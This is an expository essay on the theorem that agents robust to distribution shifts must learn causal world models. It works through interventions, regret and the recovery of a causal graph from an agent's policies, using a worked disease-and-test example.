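# Interventions in Theory and Distribution Shifts in Practice: When Robustness Implies a World Model

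## Distribution shift and interventions on a causal graph

Distribution shift is a difference between the probability distribution that a system's training data came from and the one it encounters later. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) uses a hypothetical example to show that a statistical description of a shift can fail to identify its cause, even though the right repair depends on that cause. A hospital installs a sepsis prediction program developed at another hospital, and the predictions are poor. The recorded vital signs differ between the two hospitals, so engineers reweight the training data to resemble the new records, but the predictions stay poor. The second hospital's monitoring equipment produces different numbers for the same patient, and recalibrating the measurements would have solved the problem.

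*Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent which adapts well to a large enough set of distribution shifts must have learned a causal model of its environment, whatever its architecture or training. The shifts in the theorem are mathematical operations on a graph, and the agent receives a description of each one before it acts. Deployed systems rarely get such notice. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices that use AI, and its *Request For Public Comment* (2025) lists changes in clinical practice, patient demographics, data inputs and health care infrastructure among the things that can degrade these devices' performance after release. Most current evaluation relies on past data or static benchmarks, which the agency considers a poor guide to behaviour under such changes. Whether the theorem covers these changes depends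 on what a causal model is and what counts as an intervention on it.

### Causal models and mechanisms

In a simple example, Y is whether a person has a disease (1 if sick, 0 if healthy) and X is their test result (1 if positive, 0 if negative). One person in five is sick, so P(Y=1) = 0.2. The test is positive for 90% of sick people (P(X=1|Y=1) = 0.9) and 10% of healthy people (P(X=1|Y=0) = 0.1). The disease causes the test result, so the causal graph has a single arrow, Y → X.

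A causal model is a directed graph of variables, without cycles, together with a mechanism for each variable. The mechanism is the variable's conditional distribution given its direct causes, or parents. Multiplying all the mechanisms gives the joint distribution:

P(v₁, …, vₙ) = P(v₁ | pa₁) × … × P(vₙ | paₙ)

Here vᵢ is a value of the variable Vᵢ, and paᵢ stands for the values of its parents. For the disease and the test, the formula is P(y, x) = P(y) P(x|y). The fraction of the population that is sick and tests positive is therefore 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, and the fraction that is sick and tests negative is 0.02. The fraction that is healthy and tests positive is 0.08, and the remaining 0.72 is healthy and tests negative.

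Since Y has no parents, its mechanism is the disease rate. A change in that rate therefore counts as a change of mechanism, just as a fault in the test does. *Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps* (2025) uses the term "marginal mechanism" for the mechanism of a variable without parents.

So far this is ordinary statistics, and one can factor the same joint distribution in other orders. The model becomes causal when we add the claim that an outside influence can change one factor without changing the others. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello et al., 2021) illustrates this with the altitude and average temperature of weather stations in Austria and Switzerland. The two countries have different distributions of altitude, but altitude lowers temperature through about the same physical process in both. A model of one country that stores P(altitude) and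 P(temperature|altitude) can therefore reuse P(temperature|altitude) in the other. Storing P(temperature) and P(altitude|temperature) instead would fit the data from either country equally well, but neither factor would be stable across the two countries.

### Policies, utility and regret

A doctor sees the test result X and decides whether to treat. The utility is 1 if the doctor treats a sick person or leaves a healthy one untreated, and 0 otherwise. A policy is a rule that turns observations into decisions, in this case whether to treat after a positive result and whether to treat after a negative one. Richens and Everitt represent such problems by adding a decision node and a utility node to the causal graph, with the utility function fixed in advance.

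To find the best policy, the doctor needs the probability of disease after each result. Positive results make up 0.18 + 0.08 = 0.26 of all results, so P(Y=1|X=1) = 0.18/0.26 = 0.692. Negative results make up the other 0.74, so P(Y=1|X=0) = 0.02/0.74 = 0.027. Treating has the higher expected utility when the disease is more likely than not, so the best policy is to treat if and only if the result is positive. Its expected utility is 0.18 + 0.72 = 0.90.

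Regret is the expected utility a policy loses compared with the best policy for the same environment. A doctor who never treated anyone would be right about the healthy 80% and score 0.80. The best policy scores 0.90, so the doctor's regret would be 0.10.

### Replacing a mechanism

An intervention is an outside change, deliberate or not, that replaces some mechanisms and leaves the others as they were. Schölkopf and colleagues say that changing tastes, or even a mismatch between training data and conditions of use, can be treated as interventions.

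The simplest type is the hard intervention, which forces a variable to a fixed value. The notation is do(X=x). In the product formula the factor for X drops out, every combination of values that disagrees with x gets probability zero, and all other factors remain:

P(v | do(x)) = the product of P(vᵢ | paᵢ) over all variables other than X, if v agrees with x; otherwise 0

Suppose the test breaks and shows "positive" for everyone, which is the intervention do(X=1). This removes the factor P(x|y) but leaves P(y) unchanged, so P(Y=1|do(X=1)) = 0.2, whereas the working test gave P(Y=1|X=1) = 0.692. A positive result now carries no information about the disease, because the disease no longer causes it. A doctor who keeps the old policy treats everybody and scores 0.20. The best policy is to treat nobody, which scores 0.80, so the old policy has a regret of 0.60. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026),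 in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, describe a similar fault in which a weather station's wind gauge jams and keeps reporting "no wind". An AI system that learns of the jam and answers questions about the actual wind should ignore the gauge and rely on its prior or the remaining instruments.

A soft intervention replaces a variable's conditional distribution with a new one, possibly with new parents. Correa and Bareinboim (2020), in *A Calculus for Stochastic Interventions*, give the example of a policy that cuts smoking among people under 21 by 90%. Smoking continues, but its mechanism now depends on age, which it did not before. The breadth of soft interventions creates a difficulty for a theorem about learning the graph, because one must already know the arrows to say which soft interventions are possible. For instance, if the graph contains Y → X, where Y is the disease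 and X is the test result, no intervention can make Y depend on X, since that would create a cycle.

Richens and Everitt therefore restrict their theorem to local interventions, which make sense in any graph. A local intervention applies a fixed map f to one variable's own value without looking at any other variable. The new probability of a value is the total old probability of all the values that f sends to it:

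P(vᵢ | paᵢ; σ) = the sum of P(v′ᵢ | paᵢ) over all v′ᵢ with f(v′ᵢ) = vᵢ

The symbol σ stands for the intervention. Fixing a value is the case where f is constant. Other cases are translation, such as moving an object across an image, and negation. For example, if a laboratory swaps its labels, so that "positive" means "negative", the test comes out positive for 10% of the sick and 90% of the healthy. The doctor should then treat after a negative result, which scores 0.90 again, whereas the old policy would score 0.10.

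### Mixtures and a changed disease rate

A mixture of interventions applies one of several interventions at random with stated probabilities. Adding random noise to a measurement is a mixture of translations. A change in the disease rate is also a mixture. If the rate falls from 0.2 to 0.05, perhaps because the doctor has moved from a specialist clinic to a general one, one can produce the new distribution by applying do(Y=0) with probability 0.75 and doing nothing with probability 0.25, since a quarter of 0.2 is 0.05. The test's error rates are unchanged, but the probability of disease given a positive result is now 0.045/0.14 = 0.321, so the doctor should stop treating.

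| | Original | Test stuck at positive | Disease rate 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sick, positive | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.045 |
| Sick, negative | 0.02 | 0 | 0.005 |
| Healthy, positive | 0.08 | 0.80 | 0.095 |
| Healthy, negative | 0.72 | 0 | 0.855 |
| Share of positives who are sick | 0.692 | 0.20 | 0.321 |
| Best policy | treat positives | treat nobody | treat nobody |
| Best expected utility | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
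| Regret of the original policy | 0 | 0.60 | 0.05 |

The lower disease rate harms the doctor's performance far less than the stuck test does. When the test works, the original policy is right 90% of the time at any disease rate. Lowering the rate causes a loss only because a better policy becomes available once the rate drops below 10%. A lower rate also makes a positive result less reliable. In 2020 the FDA warned health care providers about false positives from antigen tests for the coronavirus, and RAPS (2020), a professional society for regulatory affairs, reported the agency's example of a hypothetical test that gives a correct negative result for 98% of uninfected people. When 10% of the population has the disease, 80 of every 100 positive results are correct, compared with 30 of every 100 when 1% has it.

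Mixtures of interventions can produce a very wide range of distribution shifts. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2026), in *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs*, show that randomly remapping a variable's values can turn any conditional distribution over finitely many values into any other. They also show that the remapping can't be identified from the resulting distribution. For example, if a fair coin starts to land heads three times in four, the remapping may be turning half the tails into heads, or it may be turning every tail into heads and half the heads into tails. Richens and Everitt observe more broadly that mixtures of hard interventions can produce any joint distribution over the environment's variables.

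If we judged shifts only by the resulting distribution, nearly every real shift would qualify and the question would be trivial. But the theorem requires more than good performance on one new distribution. The agent must have low regret under every mixture of local interventions, and each must be a known shift, meaning that the agent has its description in advance. Richens and Everitt model the agent as a policy oracle, which maps descriptions of shifts to the policies the agent would follow under them. For the doctor, it maps "no change" to "treat positives", "test stuck" to "treat nobody" and "labels swapped" to "treat negatives". A world model is information sufficient to predict how the environment behaves, and in the theorem we compute it from the entries of this map.

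Researchers also disagree somewhat about which distribution shifts count as interventions. Schölkopf and colleagues hold that a change in a real-world distribution always comes from a change in at least one mechanism, and they expect small changes to affect only a few mechanisms. Richens and Everitt exclude shifts that alter the set of variables and shifts caused by selection, where a case's own values affect whether it enters the data. For example, if sick people stop coming to the clinic, the records change even though the disease and the test have not.

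### The same data with the arrow reversed

The doctor could not have inferred the graph from the patient records alone. The reversed graph, X → Y, in which the test result causes the disease, gives the same four probabilities when its mechanisms are P(X=1) = 0.26, P(Y=1|X=1) = 0.692 and P(Y=1|X=0) = 0.027. For instance, the probability that a patient is sick and tests positive is 0.26 × 0.692 = 0.18. No number of records from the working clinic can therefore distinguish the two models. A hidden common cause of X and Y could also produce the same table.

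The models make different predictions under an intervention. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) defines the causal effect of an intervention as the difference it makes to the expected values of the variables. With the arrow Y → X, a test stuck at positive leaves the disease rate at 0.2. With the arrow reversed, the same fault would raise the rate to 0.692. A doctor who believed in the reversed graph would keep treating everybody, expecting a score of 0.692, and would get 0.20.

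*Equivalence and Synthesis of Causal Models* (Verma and Pearl, 1990) shows that, with no hidden variables, two causal graphs are equivalent, meaning they imply the same pattern of independence, exactly when they connect the same pairs of variables and have the same colliders. A collider here is a variable that receives arrows from two unconnected variables. Y → X and X → Y connect the same pair and contain no collider, so they are equivalent. With three variables, the pattern of independence is sometimes enough to identify the graph. If X and Z are independent overall but dependent among cases with the same Y, then X → Y ← Z is the only graph that fits, barring hidden common causes and coincidental cancellations.

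According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models*, observational data can't tell us more than this when the variables are discrete and we make no assumptions about the form of the mechanisms. If the variables are continuous, the mechanisms are linear, and the noise is not normally distributed, the data can reveal the direction of an arrow even between just two variables. Time order and the results of interventions can also help. A doctor knows which way the arrow points from biology and from the fact that the infection came before the test, neither of which is in the table of four numbers.

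### Kinds of shift in deployed systems

Distribution shifts take several forms in practice. Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs P(X) changes while P(Y|X) stays fixed. Butler and colleagues give the example of a model trained on younger patients and then used on an older population. Under label shift, P(Y) changes while P(X|Y) stays fixed, as with the changed disease rate above. Under conditional shift, P(Y|X) itself changes, for instance after treatment protocols are revised. Selection changes who appears in the data. For example, people who look after their health tend to be overrepresented in medical records. Any of these shifts may happen gradually and without notice, which the literature calls drift. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) classifies drift by which component of the causal model changes. A system may also receive a new task, which changes the utility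 function but not the environment. Sometimes another party chooses the input to cause an error, for example by altering an image almost invisibly so that a vision system confuses one traffic sign with another.

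## The theorem that robust agents must learn a causal model

The good regulator theorem, which Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published in 1970, shows that at least one optimal controller of a system acts as a deterministic function of the system's state. Richens and Everitt point out that this function can be trivial, so the theorem establishes much less than its common summary, that any good controller of a system must have a model of it. Later work on causality came closer to the question of robustness. Transportability theory, for instance, determines which causal knowledge a learner needs to apply conclusions from one environment to another, provided that all the learner's assumptions are constraints on a causal graph. Neural networks exploit many other regularities, so this left open whether they could adapt without causal knowledge. Richens and Everitt answer that question by starting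 from the agent's policies instead of its assumptions.

### Three theorems

Theorem 1 concerns a perfect agent, modelled as a policy oracle that returns an optimal policy for every mixture of local interventions on the environment's variables. For almost all environments that satisfy two assumptions, explained below, one can compute from these policies the causal graph and joint distribution of all ancestors of the utility. A variable is an ancestor of the utility if a path of arrows leads from it to the utility node, including a path through the decision. In the doctor example, the disease Y is an ancestor because the utility depends on it, and the test result X is an ancestor because the doctor's decision depends on it. If the disease also causes a rash that the doctor never sees, the rash affects neither the decision nor the utility, and the policies contain no information about it.

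Theorem 2 allows for mistakes. If the agent's regret is at most δ under every mixture, one can compute an approximate model whose probabilities P′ satisfy

|P′(vᵢ | paᵢ) − P(vᵢ | paᵢ)| ≤ γ(δ)

Here γ(0) = 0, and γ grows linearly in δ when δ is small compared with the best achievable expected utility. The computed graph may omit arrows for some weak causal relations.

Theorem 3 is the converse. Given the exact causal model, one can compute an optimal policy for any soft intervention and any utility that depends on the variables in the model. If the model's probabilities are wrong by at most a small ε, the regret of the computed policies grows linearly in ε. An approximate causal model is therefore necessary and sufficient for low regret under local interventions. Because Theorem 3 covers more shifts than the other two theorems require, an agent's good policies for local interventions contain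 enough information to work out good policies for all soft interventions, although the agent itself may be unable to do so.

### The conditions

The set of shifts is very large because the interventions may act on any variable in the environment, including those the agent can't observe. The variables must also include any common cause of two others. The doctor must respond well to a stuck test, to a shift that makes every patient sick, and to every random combination of the two. Richens and Everitt assume that an agent can handle at least these shifts, though it may also meet other kinds.

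The set also includes masking, which hides some of the agent's inputs. Richens and Everitt class masking as a local intervention, but it does not fit their definition, because it removes an arrow into the decision without changing the hidden variable's value. Masking adds the requirement that an agent missing some inputs still do nearly as well as any agent could without them.

The agent receives a description of each shift, including any masking. Whoever computes the model must know the list of variables and the utility function, but needs to observe only the agent's decisions.

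The first assumption is that the decision does not affect any variable that in turn affects the utility. Classification usually satisfies this, since labelling an image does not change what is in it. The doctor's decision satisfies it because the utility compares the decision with the patient's condition at the time of the visit. A thermostat violates it because its output changes the temperature it is supposed to control. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends the result to decisions that affect the environment.

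The second assumption, domain dependence, is that no single policy is best under every distribution of the environment's variables. If the doctor could see the disease directly, "treat the sick" would be the best policy at any disease rate, whether or not the test worked. The doctor's policy would never have to change, so we could learn nothing from it about how the disease and the test are related. Domain dependence therefore requires that the agent cannot see everything the utility depends on.

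"Almost all" means that the exceptions to the theorem form a set of measure zero in the space of the environment's parameters, which are the entries of its conditional probability tables and the values of its utility function. Parameters drawn from a smooth distribution would therefore produce an exception with probability zero. One exception is an environment in which X changes the variance of Y but not its mean, and the utility is the sum of Y and the decision. Intervening on X then never changes the expected utility, so the best decision is always the same and no one can infer from the agent's policies that X affects Y. The condition excludes exact coincidences like this one but still allows near coincidences, which matter once the agent makes mistakes.

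### Finding the point where the decision switches

In the proof, a single decision shows which option the agent expects to be better, but not by how much. To measure this, we mix the intervention we are interested in with another whose consequences we already know, and find the proportion at which the agent changes its decision.

Suppose we want to learn the probability of disease when the test is stuck at positive, P(Y=1|do(X=1)), which we will call p. We hide the test result from the doctor, so that a policy is just a choice between treating and not treating. Told that do(X=1) is in force, the doctor does not treat, so p must be below one half. We then describe a mixture. With probability q the intervention is do(X=1), and with probability 1−q it is do(X=1, Y=1), which also makes the patient sick. When q = 0 the doctor treats, and when q = 1 the doctor does not. The utility gives equal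 weight to the two kinds of correct decision, so the switch comes where the disease has a probability of one half:

q × p + (1 − q) = 1/2, which gives p = 1 − 1/(2q)

The doctor switches at q = 0.625, so p = 0.2. This equals the disease rate in the ordinary clinic, as it should if the test result does not cause the disease.

If the arrow is reversed, so that the test result causes the disease, the patient records stay the same, but p is 0.692, so the best decision under do(X=1) is to treat. Mixing in do(X=1, Y=1) would never change that decision, so we mix in do(X=1, Y=0) instead. The probability of disease is then q × p, and the doctor switches at q = 0.722, which gives p = 0.5/0.722 = 0.692. We can therefore tell the two causal graphs apart from the doctor's policies, though not from any number of patient records.

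Richens and Everitt give the general formula. Let a be the best decision under the known intervention, and b the decision that the agent switches to as q rises. Let Q be the expected utility of a minus that of b under the intervention of interest, and let Δ₀ be the same difference under the known intervention. The switch comes at

q = 1 / (1 − Q/Δ₀)

For the doctor with the arrow Y → X, a is treating and b is not treating, so Q = 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 and Δ₀ = 1, which gives 1/1.6 = 0.625. We know Δ₀ from the utility function, so we can calculate Q from the observed switching point, and then the probability from Q.

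The known intervention must be able to set the variables that determine the utility to whatever values make another decision best. The proof needs masking because an agent that could see those variables would be responding to different observations on the two sides of the mixture, and we could learn nothing by comparing its decisions.

### Recovering the rest of the model

The other probabilities come from similar mixtures. To learn the test's error rates, we let the doctor see the test result again and look at what the doctor does after a positive one. We mix do(Y=1) with probability q and do(X=1, Y=0) with probability 1−q. The probability that the patient is sick and tests positive is then q × P(X=1|do(Y=1)), and the probability that the patient is healthy and tests positive is 1−q. The doctor switches decisions when these are equal, at q = 0.526, so P(X=1|do(Y=1)) = 0.474/0.526 = 0.9.

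| Probability sought | Mixed with | Test result | Switch if Y → X | Value | Switch if X → Y | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(Y=1 given do(X=1)) | do(X=1, Y=1) if Y → X; do(X=1, Y=0) if X → Y | hidden | 0.625 | 0.2 | 0.722 | 0.692 |
| P(Y=1 given do(X=0)) | do(X=0, Y=1) | hidden | 0.625 | 0.2 | 0.514 | 0.027 |
| P(X=1 given do(Y=1)) | do(X=1, Y=0) | positive | 0.526 | 0.9 | 0.794 | 0.26 |
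| P(X=1 given do(Y=0)) | do(X=1, Y=1) | positive | 0.909 | 0.1 | 0.794 | 0.26 |

If the disease causes the test result, changing X leaves the probability of disease at 0.2, while changing Y moves the probability of a positive result from 0.1 to 0.9. If the test result causes the disease, the pattern is reversed. Four switching points therefore determine the direction of the arrow and all the numbers in the model.

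In a larger graph, the proof works backwards from the utility. Suppose the disease depends on exposure to an infected person, Z, and affects 60% of exposed people and 10% of the rest. We first find these two rates by fixing Z at 1 and then at 0, using the same kind of mixture as before. Next we leave Z alone and find that the overall disease rate is 0.2. If z is the share of people who were exposed, then 0.6z + 0.1(1 − z) = 0.2, so z = 0.2. We have learned how common exposure is from a doctor who observes neither exposure nor disease. When a variable has more than two values, a local intervention can merge all but one of them, so that each equation still has a single unknown.

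In practice one would have to estimate the switching points. Richens and Everitt's algorithm draws q at random many times and records how often the agent makes each decision. The doctor with the arrow Y → X would treat in 62.5% of the draws. The theorems assume exact knowledge of the policies, which amounts to an unlimited number of queries. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, lists as an open problem how many experiments one needs if each query returns only one action sampled from the policy.

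The two environments in the example share the same patient records but call for opposite responses to a stuck test, so no training method that uses only these records can produce a doctor who is robust in both. Richens and Everitt conclude that transfer learning, or training in some environments for use in others, can involve a hidden problem of causal discovery.

### How error grows with regret

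An imperfect doctor may switch too early or too late. In the mixture of do(X=1) and do(X=1, Y=1), treating scores 1 − 0.8q and not treating scores 0.8q. If the doctor's regret can be as high as δ, either decision is acceptable when these scores differ by no more than δ, that is, when q is between (1 − δ)/1.6 and (1 + δ)/1.6. With δ = 0.05, the doctor may switch anywhere between 0.594 and 0.656, and the formula for p gives a disease rate between 0.158 and 0.238, when the true rate is 0.2. With δ = 0.10, the estimated rate is between 0.111 and 0.273. The error is about 0.8 times the regret, which is consistent with the linear growth in Theorem 2.

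Errors also make weak arrows hard to detect. Richens and Everitt compute a range for each probability and draw an arrow only if changing the supposed cause moves the effect's probability to a range that does not overlap with the old one. This procedure can miss a true arrow but never adds a false one. For example, a nearly useless test might be positive for 52% of sick people and 48% of healthy people. With a regret of up to 0.05, we could only narrow these probabilities to between 0.44 and 0.60 for the sick and between 0.41 and 0.55 for the healthy, even if the doctor happened to switch at exactly the right points. These ranges overlap, so we would have to omit the arrow from the disease to the test. The omission matters little, because a doctor can do almost as well without the test.

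The linear bound does not specify the slope, which can be very steep for variables far from the utility. In the exposure example, an error of 0.04 in the overall disease rate changes the estimate of z by 0.08, because exposure raises the risk of disease by 0.5 and we divide by that difference. If exposure raised the risk only from 0.18 to 0.28, the same error would change the estimate by 0.4. An agent with low regret can therefore reveal a good deal about the immediate causes of its utility but very little about remote, weak ones.

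### The simulation

Richens and Everitt tested the method on 1,000 environments, each with two binary variables that the agent could not observe and two possible decisions. For each environment, they randomly chose the joint distribution, the utility function and the direction of the arrow between the two variables. For example, the variables could be two diseases without directly visible signs, and the decision could be whether to prescribe a painkiller whose benefit depends on which diseases the patient has. The interventions would then be treatments that cure one disease or the other.

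The simulated agent calculated the best decision under each shift. If the worse decision also satisfied the regret bound, the agent picked one of the two at random. Richens and Everitt expressed the regret bound as a share of the difference in expected utility between the two decisions before the shift. With a bound of 30%, their algorithm found the correct graph in about 90% of the environments, whereas random guessing would find it in half. The error rate seemed to grow less than proportionally with regret. In a few cases sampling error led to impossible probabilities, so they replaced the algorithm's answer with a random guess.

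These results are evidence that the reconstruction tolerates mistakes, at least in graphs with two variables. The simulation didn't test whether trained systems learn causal models, because the agent calculated its decisions from the true environment, so the program already contained the causal model. A test of that broader claim would need to train an agent under many shifts without giving it the graph, measure its regret, and compare the reconstructed model with the environment.

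### A model computed from the agent and a model inside it

The main objection to calling the result a "world model" is that the theorems are about behaviour. They describe a calculation that an observer could perform on the agent's policies, but they don't show that the agent performs it or stores its result. Levine notes that the theorem leaves open how, or whether, the agent represents the model internally. For example, a clerk might decide whom to treat by following a manual with one entry for each possible shift. We could work out from the complete manual that the disease causes the test result, even though no entry mentions causes and the clerk could follow it without knowing what a disease is.

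There is a similar gap in economics. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy four axioms chooses as if to maximise the expected value of some utility function, but this doesn't show that people calculate expected utilities. Richens and Everitt's result is stronger than this comparison suggests in one respect. Leonard Savage's version of the theory assigns the chooser beliefs as well as a utility function, and those beliefs may be false. *General agents contain world models* (2025), which proves a separate theorem about agents that pursue many goals, contrasts such subjective beliefs with the true dynamics of the environment. Richens and Everitt measure regret in the real environment, so the model in their theorems has to be approximately true.

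Richens and Everitt describe the agent's policies as "informationally equivalent" to a causal model, meaning that one could use the policies to answer any question about correlations or the effects of interventions that one could answer with the model. The proof supports this claim, but the same information can be easier to use in one form than in another. The number 8,633 determines its prime factors, 89 and 97, but someone who knows the number may not know the factors. Similarly, an agent could have the right policy for every shift and still be unable to answer a direct question about what causes what.

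The number of possible interventions does favour something like an internal model. A binary variable has four possible local interventions: leave it alone, negate it, fix it at 0 or fix it at 1. Twenty binary variables therefore allow 4²⁰ combinations, about a trillion, not counting mixtures. No agent could store a separate entry for each, so an agent that was robust to all of them would need some compact way of generating its policies. A causal model is one such way, and Theorem 3 guarantees that it works. But this argument does not follow from the theorems, because they do not rule out other compact methods and place no limit on the agent's size.

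Later work sometimes uses a stronger reading. Friedl and colleagues, who include both Everitt and Richens, restate Theorem 2 as the result that an agent's subjective representation of its environment approaches the true model as the agent becomes more capable. They add that this representation may be implicit. The restatement adds nothing to the original theorem if "implicit" means only that one could compute the model from the agent's behaviour. Any stronger meaning needs separate evidence about the agent's internal workings.

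Richens and Everitt cite such evidence from a 2022 study by Kenneth Li and colleagues, who trained a GPT model to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. They found a representation of the board in the network's internal activity. When they altered that representation, the model's predictions changed to fit the altered board, even for positions outside the training distribution. This shows that the network used the representation, which its ordinary moves alone could not have shown.

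The calculation can also go wrong if the observer assumes the wrong utility function. Friedl and colleagues stress that the theorem takes the utility as given, whereas a trained agent's goal may differ from its training objective. Suppose the doctor considers treating a sick person three times as valuable as leaving a healthy person untreated. The doctor will then treat whenever the probability of disease exceeds 0.25, and will switch at q = 0.9375 instead of 0.625. An observer who assumed equal weights would compute a disease rate of 0.467 instead of 0.2. A further query could expose the mistake. In a mixture of do(Y=1) and do(Y=0), the doctor would switch at a disease probability of 0.25, not the 0.5 that the assumed utility implies. But this check assumes that the doctor is maximising some utility function competently. Levine notes that, without further assumptions, the same behaviour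 fits many combinations of a goal and a model. Observing the doctor only in the ordinary clinic would be even less informative, because the best policy there is the same for both directions of the arrow. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) is about the wider problem of predicting decisions in new environments from past behaviour.

### How the agent learns of the shift

Another objection is that the agent receives the description of the shift through a channel that real agents don't have. In a causal graph with a decision node, the arrows into that node represent everything the agent observes. When we hide the test result, the doctor observes nothing, yet still treats under do(X=1, Y=1) and not under do(X=1), so the description must reach the doctor from outside the graph. A real doctor learns that a test is stuck from an engineer's message or an odd run of positive results,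 and both are parts of the environment that can mislead. Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, observe that theorems of this type treat the agent as a map from a known label for the environment to a policy. They remove the label, so the agent has only its own experience to go on, and ask what its memory must then contain.

Richens and Everitt reply that known shifts are the easier case. An agent that has low regret without being told the shift would also have low regret if it were told and ignored the information. So any knowledge that an agent needs for known shifts, it also needs for unknown ones. The reasoning is valid, but no agent can have low regret across the full set of shifts without being told which one is in force. If the test result is hidden again, a doctor who does not know whether do(Y=1) or do(Y=0) is in force has to act the same way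 under both. Always treating has a regret of 1 under do(Y=0), never treating has a regret of 1 under do(Y=1), and tossing a coin has a regret of 0.5 under each. Knowing the causal model would not help. A version of the theorem for agents that are not told the shift would need to be limited to shifts that leave evidence in what the agent observes.

New data can also take the place of prior knowledge. A doctor who experimented with treatments in every new clinic could find a good policy in each one without first knowing how the disease and the test were related. This doctor counts as a policy oracle because the definition covers only the agent's final policies, not the data used to find them. Richens and Everitt therefore apply their conclusion about what an agent must have learned only to agents that adapt without retraining. For a learning system that receives new data after each shift, they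 draw the weaker conclusion that the original training data and the new data from all the shifted environments must together be enough to identify the causal model.

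## What makes robustness to a shift informative

Richens and Everitt list several familiar distribution shifts that can be represented as interventions, including moving the objects in an image, adding noise to the inputs, changing the inputs adversarially, and changing the starting state or dynamics of an environment in which an agent acts step by step. They leave out new variables, selection, and changes to the utility function or the agent's decision. Representing selection requires adding a node to the graph and conditioning on it. The theorem covers somewhat less than the list does. An agent that acts step by step usually affects its own environment, so it falls outside the original proof and needs the extension by Ceriscioli and Mohan.

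Excluding selection makes a difference, even though mixtures of hard interventions can produce any distribution over a fixed set of variables. If half the sick patients stop coming to the clinic, some mixture of hard interventions produces the distribution found in the remaining records. But an agent that is given the probabilities of that mixture hardly needs to know anything else.

### Shifts that replace everything

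Suppose the laboratory in the doctor example becomes less reliable. Of every 100 patients, 14 are now sick with a positive result, 6 are sick with a negative result, 24 are healthy with a positive result and 56 are healthy with a negative result. We can describe this shift by listing the four shares, which is formally a mixture of four hard interventions: do(Y=1, X=1) with probability 0.14, do(Y=1, X=0) with probability 0.06, and so on. Given this description, the doctor compares 14 with 24 and 6 with 56, and concludes that it is best to treat nobody. This doesn't require knowing the old disease rate, the old error rates or the direction of the arrow, so someone who had never worked in the clinic would do just as well.

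More generally, suppose a shift sets the variables in a set R to values r with stated probabilities P*(r). The expected utility of a policy π is then

the sum over c of P*(r) × (the product of P(cᵢ | paᵢ) over all variables outside R) × U(π, c)

Here c is a full assignment of values to the environment's variables, and U(π, c) is the utility when the agent follows π in c. The agent has to supply the product in the middle from its own knowledge. When R contains every variable, that product is empty. A program that takes a table of probabilities and returns the best policy would therefore have zero regret under every fully described shift, whatever distribution the variables have. It would still contain no information about the clinic.

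In each mixture used to prove Theorem 1, the intervention with known consequences sets every variable, so the new information comes only from the other intervention. The blog post *Proof Explained for Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model* explains that this other intervention is chosen to fix every variable except those on one path to the utility, so that a single unknown mechanism remains. If both interventions set every variable, we could calculate the switching point ourselves, and watching the agent switch would at most check our assumption about its utility. An agent therefore needs knowledge of its environment only for shifts that leave in place some mechanism the agent has to supply itself. This follows from the proof, but Richens and Everitt don't state it as a theorem.

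The doctor could learn of the same change in other ways. The laboratory might report that it now reverses a quarter of its results at random. This is a mixture of local interventions, and it produces the same four shares, since the test is now positive for 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70% of the sick and, by the same calculation, 30% of the healthy. To work this out, the doctor needs the old error rates and the disease rate, and must also know that the disease causes the test result. If the test result caused the disease instead, changing a result would also change the patient's condition, so a positive result would still mean a 69% chance of disease and the doctor should go on treating positives. If the laboratory instead said that it had bought a cheaper test with these new error rates, the doctor would need only the disease rate.

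| Description of the shift | What the doctor must already know | Best policy if Y → X | Best policy if X → Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| The four shares of patients | nothing about the clinic | treat nobody | treat nobody |
| A new test, positive for 70% of the sick and 30% of the healthy | the disease rate | treat nobody | the description does not fit this graph |
| A random quarter of results reversed | the disease rate, the old error rates and the direction of the arrow | treat nobody | treat positives |

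An evaluation that records only the new distribution and the doctor's score can't distinguish these three cases, which is why it matters that a policy oracle takes interventions as its input, not distributions. Friedl and colleagues likewise define a "robustly capable" agent as a map from interventions to policies that is optimal under every shift. If the definition used a map from distributions to policies, the table-reading program could satisfy it.

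### Five questions about a real shift

To judge what an agent's robustness to a real shift shows about its knowledge, we can ask:

1. Are the variables the same as before?
2. Does the shift replace some mechanisms and keep others?
3. Is the change local?
4. Does the agent receive a description of the shift, or can it infer one from what it observes?
5. Does the best policy change?

If the clinic introduces a second test, the theorem does not apply unless that test was in the graph from the start. A modeller can sometimes include a variable for the second result and set it to "not done" until the test arrives. But then the agent must also have been robust to interventions on that variable, which is a demanding condition if the agent has never seen it take another value. A new utility function is also outside the theorem, although *General agents contain world models* concludes that adapting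 to new tasks takes strictly less knowledge than adapting to new environments.

An agent may still need to know a mechanism that a shift has replaced. If a laboratory reverses all its results, the test's mechanism has changed completely, but the doctor still has to know the old error rates. A shift can also leave a mechanism unchanged without revealing whether the agent knows it. If every patient is sick, the test works as before, but the doctor can treat everyone without knowing anything about the test.

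Non-local changes give the agent extra information, because their descriptions contain part of the graph. For example, the description of the cheaper test includes how its result depends on the disease, so a good response to it is weaker evidence that the doctor already knew the direction of the arrow. Theorem 3 shows that an agent with an accurate causal model could still handle such changes.

An agent without a description of the shift may fail even when the shift changes what it observes. Reversing a quarter of the test results raises the share of positives from 26% to 38%, which a doctor who kept count would notice. But a rise in the disease rate from 20% to 35% would raise the share by the same amount. The doctor should treat nobody if the results were reversed, but should go on treating positives if the disease became more common. The doctor can't tell from the test results alone which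 has happened.

The rise in the disease rate doesn't change the best policy, so a doctor who ignored the news would have no regret. Even when a shift does call for a new decision, a single response gives only an inequality. If the doctor treats nobody when a quarter of the results are wrong, we learn only that disease must now be less likely than not after a positive result. To get an exact number, we would have to vary the proportion of reversed results and find where the decision switches, which is at one in eight.

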